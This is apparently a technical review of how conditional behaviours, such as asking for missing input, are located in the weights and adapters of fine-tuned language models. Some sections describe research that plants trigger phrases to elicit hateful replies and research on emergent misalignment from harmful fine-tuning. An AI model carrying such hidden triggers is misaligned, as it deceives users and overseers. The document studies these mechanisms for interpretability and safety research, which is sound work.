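# Locating conditional behaviours in the weights and gradients of fine-tuned language models

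## What a conditional behaviour is, and what it would mean to locate one

A conditional behaviour of a language model is a response that the model gives only when the prompt meets a certain condition. For example, if the instruction "Correct the grammar of the following text" comes before the sentence "Him go to school yesterday", a model that follows instructions returns "He went to school yesterday". If no text follows the instruction, the same model may reply "Please provide the input". The instruction is the same in both cases, and the condition is whether any text follows it.

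A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable constants called weights, often billions of them. Training sets the weights, and the model uses the same set to correct grammar, do arithmetic and ask for a missing sentence. Locating a conditional behaviour means identifying some part of the weights, or of the training that shaped them, and showing that the behaviour depends on it. The missing-input case is convenient because it is simple, harmless and easy to detect, and because Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, found it among the patterns of weight change shared by many training examples.

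### Condition, gate and response

The condition is a fact about the prompt, independent of any model, in this case that the task needs a text and the prompt has none. The response is what the model then writes, here a missing-input request, meaning a reply that asks for text, data or a file that the task needs and the prompt lacks. The gate is the part of the model's computation that makes the response depend on the condition. It can make errors, turning the response on when the condition doesn't hold or leaving it off when it does.

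The notation in *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024), which classifies the ways models decline requests, includes something close to the gate. The function r(S, I, O) equals 1 if the output O is a refusal, given the developer's standing instructions S and the input messages I. A second function, r̂(S, I), predicts from the prompt alone whether a refusal should occur. Von Recum and colleagues remark that training teaches models this second function implicitly. Finding it takes work because it isn't written down anywhere.

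Two rates describe how well a gate works. The hit rate is the share of prompts meeting the condition on which the model gives the conditional response. The false-alarm rate is the share of prompts not meeting the condition on which the model gives that response. Suppose a researcher writes 50 grammar prompts, then makes another 50 by removing the text from each. If the model asks for the text on 45 of the stripped prompts and 2 of the complete ones, its hit rate is 90% and its false-alarm rate is 4%. A model that replies "Please provide the input" to every prompt has a rate of 100% on both measures, so it has no gate.

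A single pooled figure can hide this. Rosser's test uses about 60 prompts that invite a request for clarification and about 40 neutral ones, and a pattern-matching program counts the requests. Before any edit to the model, the program counted requests on 50% of all the prompts. If none of those requests came from neutral prompts, the hit rate was about 83%. If ten did, the hit rate was about 67% and the false-alarm rate about 25%. These would be rather different gates, but the pooled figure is the same for both.

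The false-alarm rate also depends on the choice of prompts. Hardly any model answers "What is the capital of France?" by asking for a text, so a low false-alarm rate on such questions is easy to achieve. The complete twin of each stripped prompt is a harder control, because it keeps the instruction, the topic and the phrase "the following text" and differs only in whether the text is present, which is what the gate is supposed to respond to.

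If a researcher edits the weights and the hit rate drops to zero, the rate alone doesn't show whether the gate now stays shut on every prompt or still works while the model has lost the wording of the request. What the model writes instead can help distinguish the two. If it invents a sentence and corrects it, it is behaving as though the text were there, which suggests a shut gate. If it replies "There is nothing here to correct", it has still detected that the text is missing.

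### How instruction data teaches the request, and its opposite

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on instructions paired with good answers. Von Recum and colleagues name it as one of the main stages in which models learn to decline requests, and they note that large developers mostly keep their instruction-tuning datasets private. Alpaca is an exception, an older dataset that is open to inspection.

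In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started from 175 instruction-output pairs written by people and prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to produce more in the same style. They got about 52,000 instructions with answers for less than $500, and fine-tuned Meta's seven-billion-weight LLaMA model on them. Because text-davinci-003 wrote the answers, the training set included its usual responses to impossible tasks.

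Each Alpaca example has an instruction, an input that may be empty, and an output. For the grammar task, the instruction field would hold "Correct the grammar of the following text" and the input field would hold the sentence. An empty input field is not the condition, because it does not reliably indicate that the text the task needs is missing. *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) reprints an example with the instruction 'Translate the phrase "Bonne chance" into English', no input, and the output "Good luck." Nothing is missing, since the phrase is in the instruction. *CoachLM* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) gives the instruction "Generate a creative title for this article" with the input "[Link to an article]", so the field is full but the article is absent. A gate that checked only whether the field was empty would be wrong on both examples.

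Alpaca also gives a model conflicting examples of how to respond to tasks it cannot do. Some outputs indicate a problem, though not very helpfully. For "Design a company logo", which a text-only model cannot do, the output is only a marker meaning no output, and for "Design a poster to advertise a product" it is "No output required." Another output reads "The font size has been increased to 12 points." This reports the job as done, although there was no document or font to change.

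A review of Alpaca by Liu and colleagues gives a rough idea of how common such prompts are. Seventeen language experts looked through about 6,000 randomly drawn examples and excluded 1,088 before revising the rest. They excluded 41.7% of the 1,088 because the key content of the instruction was invalid, as with the placeholder link. That is roughly 450 examples, or 7.5% of the sample, which would mean about 3,900 in the full dataset if the sample is representative. Another 6.5% of the excluded examples needed images, video or audio, such as a request to list the products in a photo. The experts sorted these examples by what was wrong with the task, so the figures measure how often the condition (or something near it) occurs in the data, but not how often the output asks for the missing material.

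The mix of outputs matters because fine-tuning lowers the loss, a number that is large when the model gives low probability to the output in the training example. Suppose only two replies are possible, a request or a made-up result, and the output is a request in a share p of the examples with missing text. If the model produces a request with probability q, the average loss on those examples is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is smallest at q = p. So if the share is 70%, a model that fits the data produces a request 70% of the time when its replies are sampled at random. If it always produces the more likely reply, it produces a request every time when the share is 70% and never when the share is 40%.

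This assumes that the model cannot tell the two groups of examples apart, but often it can. For example, the responses that ask for the missing input might be mostly on grammar and summary tasks, and those that pretend to have done the work mostly on formatting tasks. The model would then learn a narrower gate than "the input is missing", and would ask for a missing paragraph but pretend to resize a missing document. Anyone looking for the gate should know which of these the training could have produced.

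Cleaning the data can unintentionally shift the mix. Chen and colleagues had ChatGPT grade each example for accuracy from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. This removed both flags from the training set, because the logo example scored 2.0 and the poster example 2.5. ChatGPT commented in both cases that the assistant had given no response. Liu and colleagues instead left their excluded examples in the data for later training, to keep their comparisons fair.

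Fine-tuning also may not create the whole behaviour. *Can Tool-augmented Large Language Models be Aware of Incomplete Conditions?* (2024) compared Llama-2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion weights with their instruction-tuned versions at recognising tasks that lacked something necessary. The untuned models generally did better at every size. The models only had to judge whether something was missing, which is easier than asking for it unprompted in the middle of a task, and they all came from one family. Still, the result makes it plausible that a model can detect the gap before instruction tuning, and that the tuning determines what the model does after detecting it.

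### Other ways of declining

Several kinds of reply resemble a missing-input request, sometimes even in their wording. Abstention is declining to answer because the question cannot be answered reliably. If a user asks who will win an election in 2050, no text they could paste in would settle it. A safety refusal is declining because the request is harmful or disallowed, such as a request for a phishing email. In that case the model usually has everything it needs to comply. Von Recum and colleagues call safety refusals "should not" and the rest "cannot", and observe that most collections of refusals focus on "should not".

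Ambiguous requests are the hardest to distinguish from requests with missing input. A model asked to translate "bank" into French might reasonably ask whether the user means a riverbank or a financial institution. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by where the uncertainty lies. An ambiguous request leaves unclear which problem the user is posing, while an underspecified request poses a clear problem but omits a fact needed to solve it. The stripped grammar prompt is underspecified because the user clearly wants something corrected.

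Huang and colleagues define this second case exactly. They describe a problem by its variables, the constraints on them, the values already given and a target, which is the variable the user wants to know. The information is sufficient if the target comes out the same for every way of filling in the unknown values that fits the constraints and the given values. Otherwise, the problem is underspecified. The degree of underspecification, k, is the size of the smallest set of further variables whose values would always determine the target. For the grammar prompt, k is 1, because supplying the text would be enough to determine what to correct. For "Translate the following text into the language given below", with neither the text nor the language supplied, k is 2.

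They add that ambiguity is usually visible because the request contains the competing readings, while underspecification leaves no such trace and a model can fill in a missing value without saying so. In their check on clinical exam questions, a model with 30 billion weights still guessed the right option in 58% to 69% of cases when patient information was deliberately left out, compared with 86% to 91% when it had the full information. The grammar prompt is an unusually easy case, because the words "the following text" make the gap obvious and the model could not guess the user's sentence. That makes the behaviour easy to study, but a gate found in this case might only detect the word "following" with no text after it.

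Papers do not always label these behaviours separately. Rosser labels "Please provide the input" as "refusal", although the program that counts it searches for requests for clarification. Whether a model uses the same mechanism for all these replies is an open empirical question, so a result about safety refusals may not apply to requests for missing input.

### Weights, gradients and activations

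The weight update is the model's weights after fine-tuning minus its weights before, with one number for each weight. It contains everything the model learned in fine-tuning, mixed together.

Many researchers fine-tune a model by training only a small addition to its weights, called a LoRA adapter. Most weights are arranged in matrices, which are large tables of numbers. A LoRA adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a weight matrix W, so that W becomes W + BA and only B and A change in training. If W is 2,000 by 2,000 and the adapter's rank (the shorter dimension of B and A) is 8, there are 32,000 trainable numbers instead of 4 million. Rosser attached rank-8 adapters to two matrices in each of the 34 layers of Gemma-3 4B IT, a Google model with about four billion weights, for a total of 2.2 million trainable numbers.

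A per-example gradient is a list with one number for each trainable weight, giving the rate at which the loss on one training example changes as that weight increases. In Rosser's set-up, each list has 2.2 million numbers. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction to the gradient, because that lowers the loss fastest for a small step. If two examples have gradients pointing in similar directions, a small training step on one also lowers the loss on the other.

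A model processes a prompt token by token and layer by layer, where a token is a word or piece of a word. An activation is the vector of numbers the model computes at a given layer and token, and it exists only during that run. The weights are the same for both versions of the grammar prompt, so a working gate must produce some difference between their activations.

A steering vector is a fixed vector added to activations to change behaviour. Researchers often make one by averaging the activations on each of two sets of prompts, say with and without the text, and subtracting one average from the other. The same vector is added on every prompt, so it has no gate of its own, and steering towards requests can raise the false-alarm rate along with the hit rate. Rosser also uses "steering vector" for a direction v that is added to or subtracted from the weights θ with step size α, giving θ ± αv.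 This is a weight edit, and its effect on the activations varies with the prompt.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

"We found where the behaviour is" could mean any of these:

1. The behaviour sits in few weights.
2. The behaviour corresponds to one direction of weight change.
3. The behaviour comes from an identifiable group of training examples.
4. A researcher can change the behaviour without changing the others.

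Localisation, in its usual sense, is the claim about few weights, that a behaviour depends on an identified small part of the model. Separability is the claim that the behaviour can be changed alone. People often confuse the two, but a model with two weights, a and b, shows how they differ. Suppose the tendency to request missing text is a + b and the tendency to give short answers is a − b. Changing either weight by itself changes both tendencies, but adding 1 to both weights raises the first tendency by 2 and leaves the second unchanged. The request is therefore separable even though it depends on every weight in the model, and the same arithmetic works with a million weights. Now suppose both tendencies equal a. The request then depends on a single weight, but changing it also changes the tendency to give short answers.

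Any edit moves the weights in some single direction, so the claim about one direction is trivial unless it also means that changes at right angles to that direction leave the behaviour roughly as it was. This condition can fail even when few weights are involved. If requests on grammar prompts depend on a and requests on translation prompts depend on b, the behaviour sits in two weights and still needs two directions to describe it. The condition can also hold when many weights are involved, as in the a + b case, where the direction has a non-zero entry for every weight.

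Identifying the training examples that caused a behaviour does not show how the finished weights produce it. Suppose that retraining without 400 particular examples makes a model stop asking for missing input. Those examples were necessary for the behaviour in that training run, but their gradients may be spread over every layer and point in many directions. The same examples may also have taught the model to be brief and polite, so the retrained model could lose those traits too. A researcher can also find a clean, usable direction for a behaviour that the fine-tuning data never taught. Gemma-3 4B IT, for example, had already been instruction-tuned before it was trained on Rosser's 5,000 examples, and it may well have asked for missing input already.

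Showing that a behaviour is separable does not show how it arose, and shows little about how it is arranged in the weights, because an edit only acts on the current weights. Separability is also the hardest of the four to establish, because it concerns everything else the model does and any test covers a finite list. If an edit removes requests for missing input, checking that arithmetic still works is an easy test. The edit is more likely to damage related behaviours, such as abstaining, asking about ambiguous requests, and correcting grammar when the text is provided.

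## Behavioural tests: how well models learn to decline when something is missing

The easiest way to study a gate is to send a model prompts with and without the necessary piece and read the replies. This needs no access to the weights, so it works on closed models as well as open ones. Most published tests delete the facts from a maths problem, the city from a weather query or the year from a question about company accounts. Few use the grammar prompt or anything like it. The tests differ a good deal in what they count as a correct reply.

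### Abstention across twenty datasets

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and answerable ones for comparison. The unanswerable questions fall into six scenarios. In four of them, the question has no known answer, rests on a false premise, depends on personal opinion, or concerns events too recent for the model's training data. The other two are underspecified intent, which roughly corresponds to an ambiguous request, and underspecified context, which roughly corresponds to a request that omits a necessary fact. An example of underspecified context is a dog owner asking how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram without mentioning the dog's weight.

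Underspecified context is the scenario closest to the missing-input case, and Kirichenko and colleagues built three datasets for it by deletion. They took maths and science problems that give some facts before a final question, kept one copy intact, and cut everything before the question from the other. A problem like "A bakery makes 12 loaves an hour and is open for 6 hours. How many loaves does it make?" would become "How many loaves does it make?" Each shortened prompt therefore has a complete version to compare it with, which is the harder kind of control. But the cut is drastic, and an unexplained "it" shows that something is missing, much as "the following text" does in the grammar prompt.

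Under their definition, a reply counts as abstention if it avoids a definite answer, whether by admitting ignorance, adding a caveat or asking for the missing detail. A model that asks for the dog's weight therefore scores the same as one that replies "I can't answer that", although only the first requests the missing input. A small language model judged the replies and matched human labels on 88% of a checked sample.

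The main score is recall, which is the hit rate for abstention in this broad sense. Kirichenko and colleagues also measured precision, the share of a model's abstentions that fell on unanswerable questions, and found it generally high. High precision doesn't guarantee a low false-alarm rate, because precision also depends on the proportion of questions that are unanswerable. For a model with a hit rate of 60% and a precision of 95%, the false-alarm rate is about 3% if half the questions are unanswerable, but about 28% if nine in ten are.

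Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a medical dataset with missing patient details. Within the Llama 3.1 family, increasing the size from 8 to 405 billion weights barely changed the average. These models all date from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. The before-and-after comparisons remain more useful because they hold the starting model fixed and vary only the training.

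One of these comparisons uses Tülu 3, an open series of models with a copy saved after each stage of training. Fine-tuning on example answers and then on human preferences raised abstention in most scenarios but lowered it on underspecified context, most sharply during fine-tuning on example answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few prompts with missing context. This is plausible and fits the earlier finding that untuned Llama-2 models were generally better than tuned ones at recognising incomplete tasks, but it remains a guess until somebody retrains a model on different examples.

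They also compared two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before answering, with the instruction-tuned models they came from. Abstention was 24% lower on average after the reasoning training, and it fell even on maths and science, the subjects that training targets. Raising the reasoning limit of one of the two, s1.1, from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed flat on the stripped grade-school problems and fell on another set of unanswerable word problems. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when its reasoning effort varied, so this pattern may not hold for every reasoning model.

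The models often expressed doubt in their working before giving a confident final answer, and sometimes they made up the missing fact. This doubt may not show that a model detected the gap and failed to act on it, because s1.1's training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work on any problem. When the judge also read the working, precision dropped, which means the models expressed doubt on answerable questions too.

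A system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that described when to abstain raised recall for both kinds of model without significantly reducing precision. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that this addresses the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty, but the result suggests that the models could tell apart more of these questions than their default behaviour showed. Changing the system prompt does not change the weights, so a gate that seems absent under one prompt may work under another, and a search for it in the weights has to keep the system prompt constant.

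### Deleting one detail

Treviño, Contant and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models*, removed much less information. They gave models access to 906 working online tools, such as a weather service, and wrote 599 under-specified queries by manually removing a necessary detail from queries that contained everything the tools needed. For example, "What is the weather in Pittsburgh?" became "What is the weather?" They started with only 575 complete queries, but some had several details that could be removed.

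They then asked each model whether the query gave enough information, and counted "no" and "I don't know" as recognising the gap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised the gap in 42% of the stripped queries, Llama 70B in 19%, GPT-4o in 18% and the smallest Llama in 2%. GPT-4o never reported a gap in the complete queries, and Claude did in 6% of them. Qwen 72B reported a gap in 8% of the stripped queries and 6% of the complete ones, so its answer hardly depended on whether anything was missing.

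A model's answer to a direct question can differ from what it does during a task. When Treviño and colleagues let the models ask a person for help, they did so on 21% to 61% of the under-specified queries. Even 21% is higher than the awareness rate of every model except Claude. The pass rate also rose substantially, so at least some of these exchanges supplied the missing information.

Some queries labelled as missing a needed detail may not be missing one. On 33% of the stripped queries, GPT-4o said it had enough information and then passed the task, as graded by copies of GPT-4o. Either some of the removed details were not essential, or the graders accepted answers to a slightly different question from the one the user asked. If the details were not essential, going ahead was reasonable, and counting it as a miss understates how well the gate works.

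Newer models handle simple cases of missing information well. Huang and colleagues, who defined the degree of underspecification k, tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and several open-weight models on problems with one or more hidden values. The models solved grade-school equations with masked quantities so reliably that the team had to build a harder version with more variables and longer chains of dependence.

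At each turn of the main test, the model either asks for the value of one variable or gives its final answer. Each problem appears several times with the same given facts but a different hidden answer, so a model can't succeed by always guessing the most likely answer. Huang and colleagues record whether the final answer is right and, separately, whether the model had collected enough information to determine it.

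Across the 5,251 problems, the models generally recognised that something was missing but underestimated how much. On logic problems with k = 2, they underestimated k about four times as often as they overestimated it. Telling them the true k improved their choice of questions only slightly, and they often stopped asking too soon. They could solve the logic problems when given all the missing values, so reasoning was not the obstacle there. A similar failure on the translation prompt that lacks both the text and the target language would be to ask for the text but guess the language.

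These results probably overstate how well the models would do in ordinary conversation, because the test includes asking a question as an option at every turn. A request like "Correct the grammar of the following text" does not suggest that a question is an acceptable reply.

### Training a model to ask, and to ask at the right time

In *ClarifyCoder*, Wu, Khaku and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned code-writing models to question faulty instructions. They define a problem as ambiguous if the user would reject some of the programs that satisfy its stated requirements. For example, "Return list with elements incremented by a number" is ambiguous because it doesn't give the number. A problem is incomplete if adding a missing requirement would narrow these programs to exactly the ones the user would accept, and inconsistent if no program can satisfy the stated requirements.

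They had Google's Gemini rewrite programming problems to introduce each kind of fault and write suitable clarifying questions, then fine-tuned models on the results. One test problem breaks off mid-sentence, just before stating the property that two list elements should have. The original DeepSeek Coder wrote a program anyway, while the fine-tuned version asked for the rest of the description. Overall, the rate of asking rose by 40 percentage points and the rate of good questions by 30, and the models kept their ability to write code.

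If every training example ends in a question, the model can fit the data by always asking, so Wu and colleagues mixed the faulty problems with ordinary ones. As with Alpaca's conflicting outputs, a model that can't tell the two kinds apart does best by asking at a rate equal to the share of faulty problems. To lower its loss further, it has to learn some difference between them, which need not be the fault itself. The faulty examples carry a system prompt that presents a choice between asking and writing code. If the ordinary examples lack that prompt, the model could learn to ask whenever it appears. A fair test would put the same system prompt in front of complete problems and count how often the model asks a question.

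In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) measured both rates. Their main dataset consists of questions about financial tables. In a typical ambiguous query, the user asks for an amount without giving the year, although the table covers two. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights by reinforcement learning. The model made several attempts at each query, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. Another model, GPT-4o, played the user.

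Training added two rewards to the usual one for a correct answer. The first measures how useful the user's reply was. A fixed copy of the model estimates the log-probability of the correct answer with and without the reply, and the reward is proportional to the difference, within set limits. The second encourages the model to ask only when the query is ambiguous. With ρ = 0.3, the model gains ρ if it asks on an ambiguous query and loses ρ if it doesn't. On a clear query, it loses ρ if it asks and gets nothing if it answers directly.

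| Method, tested on 1,952 queries | Asks on ambiguous queries | Asks on clear queries |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted to answer directly | 0% | 0% |
| Prompted to ask first | 100% | 100% |
| Prompted to choose for itself | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Fine-tuned on example conversations | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, neither added reward | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, usefulness reward only | 17.1% | 3.6% |
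| Reinforcement learning, timing bonus only | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, both rewards | 87.3% | 26.0% |

A single instruction can produce a perfect hit rate, but it also produces a false-alarm rate of 100%. When the prompt left the choice to the model, the model asked for clarification more often on clear queries than on ambiguous ones. The fine-tuned model never asked, despite training on about 1,300 conversations that included clarification, so imitation doesn't always teach a model to ask, let alone when to ask. Only the versions with the timing bonus had a large gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

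The bonus doesn't always require a gate either. Suppose a share s of the queries is ambiguous. A model that always asks earns an average bonus of ρs − ρ(1 − s), or ρ(2s − 1), while a perfect gate earns ρs. On the financial data, where s is 16%, always asking earns −0.68ρ, which is worse than the −0.16ρ from never asking. But Li and colleagues also trained on a dataset where 79% of the questions are ambiguous. There, always asking earns 0.58ρ, nearly three quarters of the 0.79ρ that a perfect gate earns.

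Adding the timing bonus raised both rates in the table. A standard signal detection calculation suggests that the training made the model better at separating ambiguous queries from clear ones, as well as readier to ask. The calculation assumes that the model gives each query a score for ambiguity and asks when the score passes a threshold, and that the scores of clear and ambiguous queries form two bell curves of equal width. The two rates then determine the distance between the curves, which is about 0.8 standard deviations without the timing bonus and about 1.8 with both rewards. However, these results come from a single training run.

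Despite its 87% hit rate, the resulting model still asked many unnecessary questions. If 16% of the test queries are ambiguous, as in the full dataset, about 61% of its questions went to users whose queries were already clear. It asked far less often on general-knowledge questions from outside its training, on 5.6% of one set and 9.4% of another.

*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a model asks a question separately from how well it judges when to ask. Tested on a mix of vague and fully specified instructions, the paper's trained model, which has 4 billion weights, asked a question on 85.6% of the vague ones. Its judgement accuracy, which also counts whether it went ahead on the fully specified ones, was 83.95%. Other methods with similar asking rates differed substantially in judgement accuracy.

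The second figure is an average over the two kinds of instruction, weighted by how common each is. It is lower than the first, so the model must have scored below 83.95% on the fully specified instructions, which means its false-alarm rate was above 16%. If a fifth of the instructions were fully specified, the rate would be about 23%. For comparison, the untrained model's judgement accuracy was 65.7%, and fine-tuning on demonstrations raised it to 77.5%.

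CLEAT trains the model on the value of asking, rather than on whether something is missing. From the same point in a conversation, the model finishes the task several times after asking about a detail and several times without asking that question. The value of the question is the difference in average success, which can be zero even when a detail is missing. When a user asked for a script to average the values in a CSV file without naming a column, the untrained model used the first column. The trained model wrote a script that lets the user choose the column by name, which handles the missing detail without a question. A test that counts only questions would score both replies as misses.

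### The same replies from different mechanisms

CLEAT is a rare case where the designers know where part of the gate is. A separate network, with about 0.67 million trainable weights, takes an activation from the original model as input and predicts the value of each possible question. If no prediction is positive, the main model continues alone and can still ask its own questions. When Huang and colleagues removed this network and had the main model choose from the same list of questions, the score on a travel-planning test fell only from 63.7% to 59.5%. The untrained model scored 26.7%. Someone who saw only the conversations could not tell which component had triggered a question.

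An ordinary fine-tuned model has no such labelled part, and several arrangements could produce the 90% hit rate and 4% false-alarm rate in the grammar example. The model might have one detector for missing material that serves every task, or separate detectors for grammar, translation and summaries. It might instead tend to ask for material after any such instruction, with the presence of a text suppressing the request. Prompts from unfamiliar tasks can help narrow this down, since a general detector should carry over better than narrow ones. These tests are not conclusive, because a narrow detector may happen to cover the new task and a general one may fail on unfamiliar wording.

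Failures are just as hard to interpret. A model that invents a sentence and corrects it may not have detected that the text was missing, or it may have detected this and answered anyway, which measurements of activations suggest does happen. Repairing the first fault would need a better detector, and repairing the second would need a stronger link between the detector and the reply. The effect of trying to remove the behaviour would depend on whether different tasks share a detector. Disabling a shared detector would stop requests for missing text on every kind of task, while disabling one of many narrow detectors would leave most of those requests in place. A researcher couldn't predict which would happen from the two rates alone.

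## Theory and planted conditions: how a small weight update can carry a condition

Behavioural tests don't show where a detector sits or how big it has to be. We can work out part of this with arithmetic, because the smallest weight change that makes a response depend on a condition is easy to write down. Experiments with planted conditions help with the rest. Researchers train a model to behave differently whenever a chosen phrase, called a trigger, appears in the prompt. They then know exactly what the detector has to respond to, which nobody knows for a behaviour a model picked up from the Alpaca dataset.

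### A gate made of two vectors

The smallest LoRA adapter has rank 1, which means that B is a single column of numbers, b, and A is a single row, a. When an activation h enters the layer, the adapter adds

b(a·h)

to the layer's output. Here a·h is the dot product of a and h, the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is a single number, so the adapter always adds some multiple of b. The vector a acts as the detector, because it sets the size of the multiple, and b produces the response.

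Suppose an activation h has only two entries. It is (2, 1) when the grammar prompt lacks its text and (0.1, 3) when the text is there. With a = (1, 0), the gate value a·h is 2 without the text and 0.1 with it. If b pushes the model towards "Please provide the input", the push is 20 times stronger when the text is missing.

The gate still leaks a little, because its value is 0.1 rather than zero. A linear gate closes completely only when a is at right angles to the activation. Changing a to (1, −1/30) achieves this for (0.1, 3) and still gives about 1.97 for (2, 1). But another complete prompt might produce the activation (0.3, 2), where the new gate value is about 0.23, and in two dimensions only the zero vector is at right angles to both. Real activations have thousands of entries, which leaves more room to find a suitable a, but activations from ordinary text also vary in many directions.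 An update that had no effect outside its own task would have a property called weight disentanglement, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

Leakage can also come from a component shared by all activations. If m is the average activation over all prompts, then a·h = a·m + a·(h − m). Only the last term varies with the prompt. If a·m is much larger than that term, the adapter adds nearly the same vector for every prompt, so it barely works as a gate.

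Later layers can correct for a small leak because they are nonlinear. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. Suppose the logit for starting a request begins 3 below the logit for starting a correction, and each unit of gate value raises it by 2. The request logit then ends up 1 above the correction logit when the text is missing and 2.8 below it when the text is present. A model that always picks the likelier reply asks for the text only when it is missing. A model that samples between the two replies asks 73% of the time on the stripped prompt and 5.7% on the complete one, compared with 4.7% on both before the update, so the leak raises the false-alarm rate by one percentage point.

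A threshold on the gate value cannot always tell a complete prompt from the stripped one. A complete prompt with the activation (2, 5), for example, also has a gate value of 2, so later layers would have to use the other entry.

*Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues, 2026) builds a threshold into the adapter itself. The adapter sets negative gate values to zero, then keeps only the k largest at each token. It would set the 0.1 in the example to zero whenever k other gates had larger values.

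This also removes an ambiguity in ordinary adapters of rank 2 or more. Suppose one gate detects missing text and adds b₁, while another detects a grammar task and adds b₂. Their sum can be written in two ways:

b₁(a₁·h) + b₂(a₂·h) = ½(b₁ + b₂)((a₁ + a₂)·h) + ½(b₁ − b₂)((a₁ − a₂)·h)

The right-hand side has two gates that each mix the two conditions, yet the weight update is identical, so reading the rows of A one by one can't show which conditions the adapter detects. In the thresholded version, the two descriptions give different outputs, so each gate can be interpreted on its own.

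To test their adapters, Masiak and colleagues planted a trigger in three models. They trained on 10,000 instructions from a cleaned version of Alpaca, plus 500 of them repeated with a trigger tag and a hateful reply. In each model they found a set of adapter gates that was necessary for the hateful reply and could produce it with the adapter's other gates switched off. They never changed the original weights, so the result shows which parts of the adapter matter, but not whether the original weights help detect the trigger.

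### Do trained adapters contain a detector?

An adapter can hold both a detector and a response, but training may not use both. Huang, Carvalho and colleagues tested the two factors separately in *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026). They trained rank-4 adapters to label each token of a summary as faithful or unfaithful to the source document, then merged the adapters into the ordinary text-generating model. The model's own summaries became more faithful, although nobody had trained the adapters to generate text.

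They tested A as a detector by projecting activations onto its rows and measuring how well the result separated faithful from unfaithful tokens. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faithful token scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one, so 0.5 is chance. In Qwen3-8B, AUROC averaged 0.75 with their training method and 0.63 with ordinary fine-tuning. They tested B by taking the average difference between faithful and unfaithful tokens, passing it through B, and pushing the model along the resulting direction by varying amounts. With their method, a negative push made summaries less faithful and a moderate positive push made them more faithful. The effect was much weaker in the ordinarily fine-tuned model.

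Of two other training methods, one learned from pairs of better and worse summaries, and the other labelled whole summaries instead of tokens. Both produced an A that separated the tokens about as poorly as ordinary fine-tuning did but, more surprisingly, a B that clearly steered the model. An adapter can therefore contain a usable response even when its detector is weak.

The high score for token labelling is less surprising, since the model is trained directly on that classification. Ordinary fine-tuning better shows how a model learns to request missing input, and in that setting the average detector was weak. However, an average over many layers and matrices could hide one good detector, which may be enough to produce the behaviour.

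Individual gates can be examined more closely in emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too. Nine rank-1 adapters, one in each of nine layers of Qwen2.5-14B, are enough to cause this in about 11% of answers. Nine numbers per token, one gate value for each adapter, fully describe what the adapters do. A simple classifier given only those numbers distinguishes harmful medical answers from sound ones with 69% accuracy, so the gates carry some information about the condition but don't track it closely.

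Two of the nine gates carry most of the information that separates harmful medical answers from other harmful answers, and six others help separate harmful from sound answers outside medicine. Steering with subsets of the adapters supports this division. The fine-tuning therefore had an effect specific to medicine as well as the general effect that gives the phenomenon its name.

Rank-1 adapters can also support more demanding behaviour. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) describes a rank-1 adapter on every projection matrix of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Together, the adapters recovered most of the reasoning improvement from full fine-tuning. They have 448 gate values per token, so "rank 1" does not mean that a single number controls the whole behaviour.

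### When the gate does almost nothing

If the shared part of the activations dominates, an adapter adds roughly the same vector every time. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that something close to this happens in several well-known experiments. Out-of-context reasoning is a fine-tuned model's ability to use scattered training facts in situations unlike its training. For example, a model trained on the distances between "City 12345" and other cities may later be able to name the city.

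They used Gemma 3 12B and four tasks from earlier research:

- In the risk task, the model learns always to choose the risky option, or always the safe one, and must later describe its own attitude to risk.
- In the location task, it learns distances and directions from a disguised city and must later identify it.
- In the function task, it learns the outputs of a disguised function, such as 3x + 2, and must later describe the function.
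- In the trigger task, it learns to choose riskily when a trigger is present and safely otherwise, and must later report that it has a trigger.

Wang and colleagues attached rank-64 adapters to the MLP, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. They compared adapters in all layers with a single adapter on one matrix in one layer. On the risk task, a single adapter around layers 20 to 30 did as well as the full set, and performance peaked near layer 22. On the function and location tasks, the full set almost completely failed the later test, while a single adapter had some success, probably because it overfitted less.

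They then recorded the vectors that a single-layer adapter added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Almost all pairs of the recorded vectors had a similarity close to 1 or −1.

This alone doesn't show that the gate is unimportant. A rank-1 adapter adds only multiples of b, so its vectors are always parallel, however well its gate works. The similarity result shows that an adapter able to add vectors in 64 independent directions used essentially one. To test whether the varying size of the added vector mattered, Wang and colleagues replaced the adapter with a fixed vector taken from its outputs. The fixed vector also produced the generalisation on the function task, but less reliably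 and less strongly.

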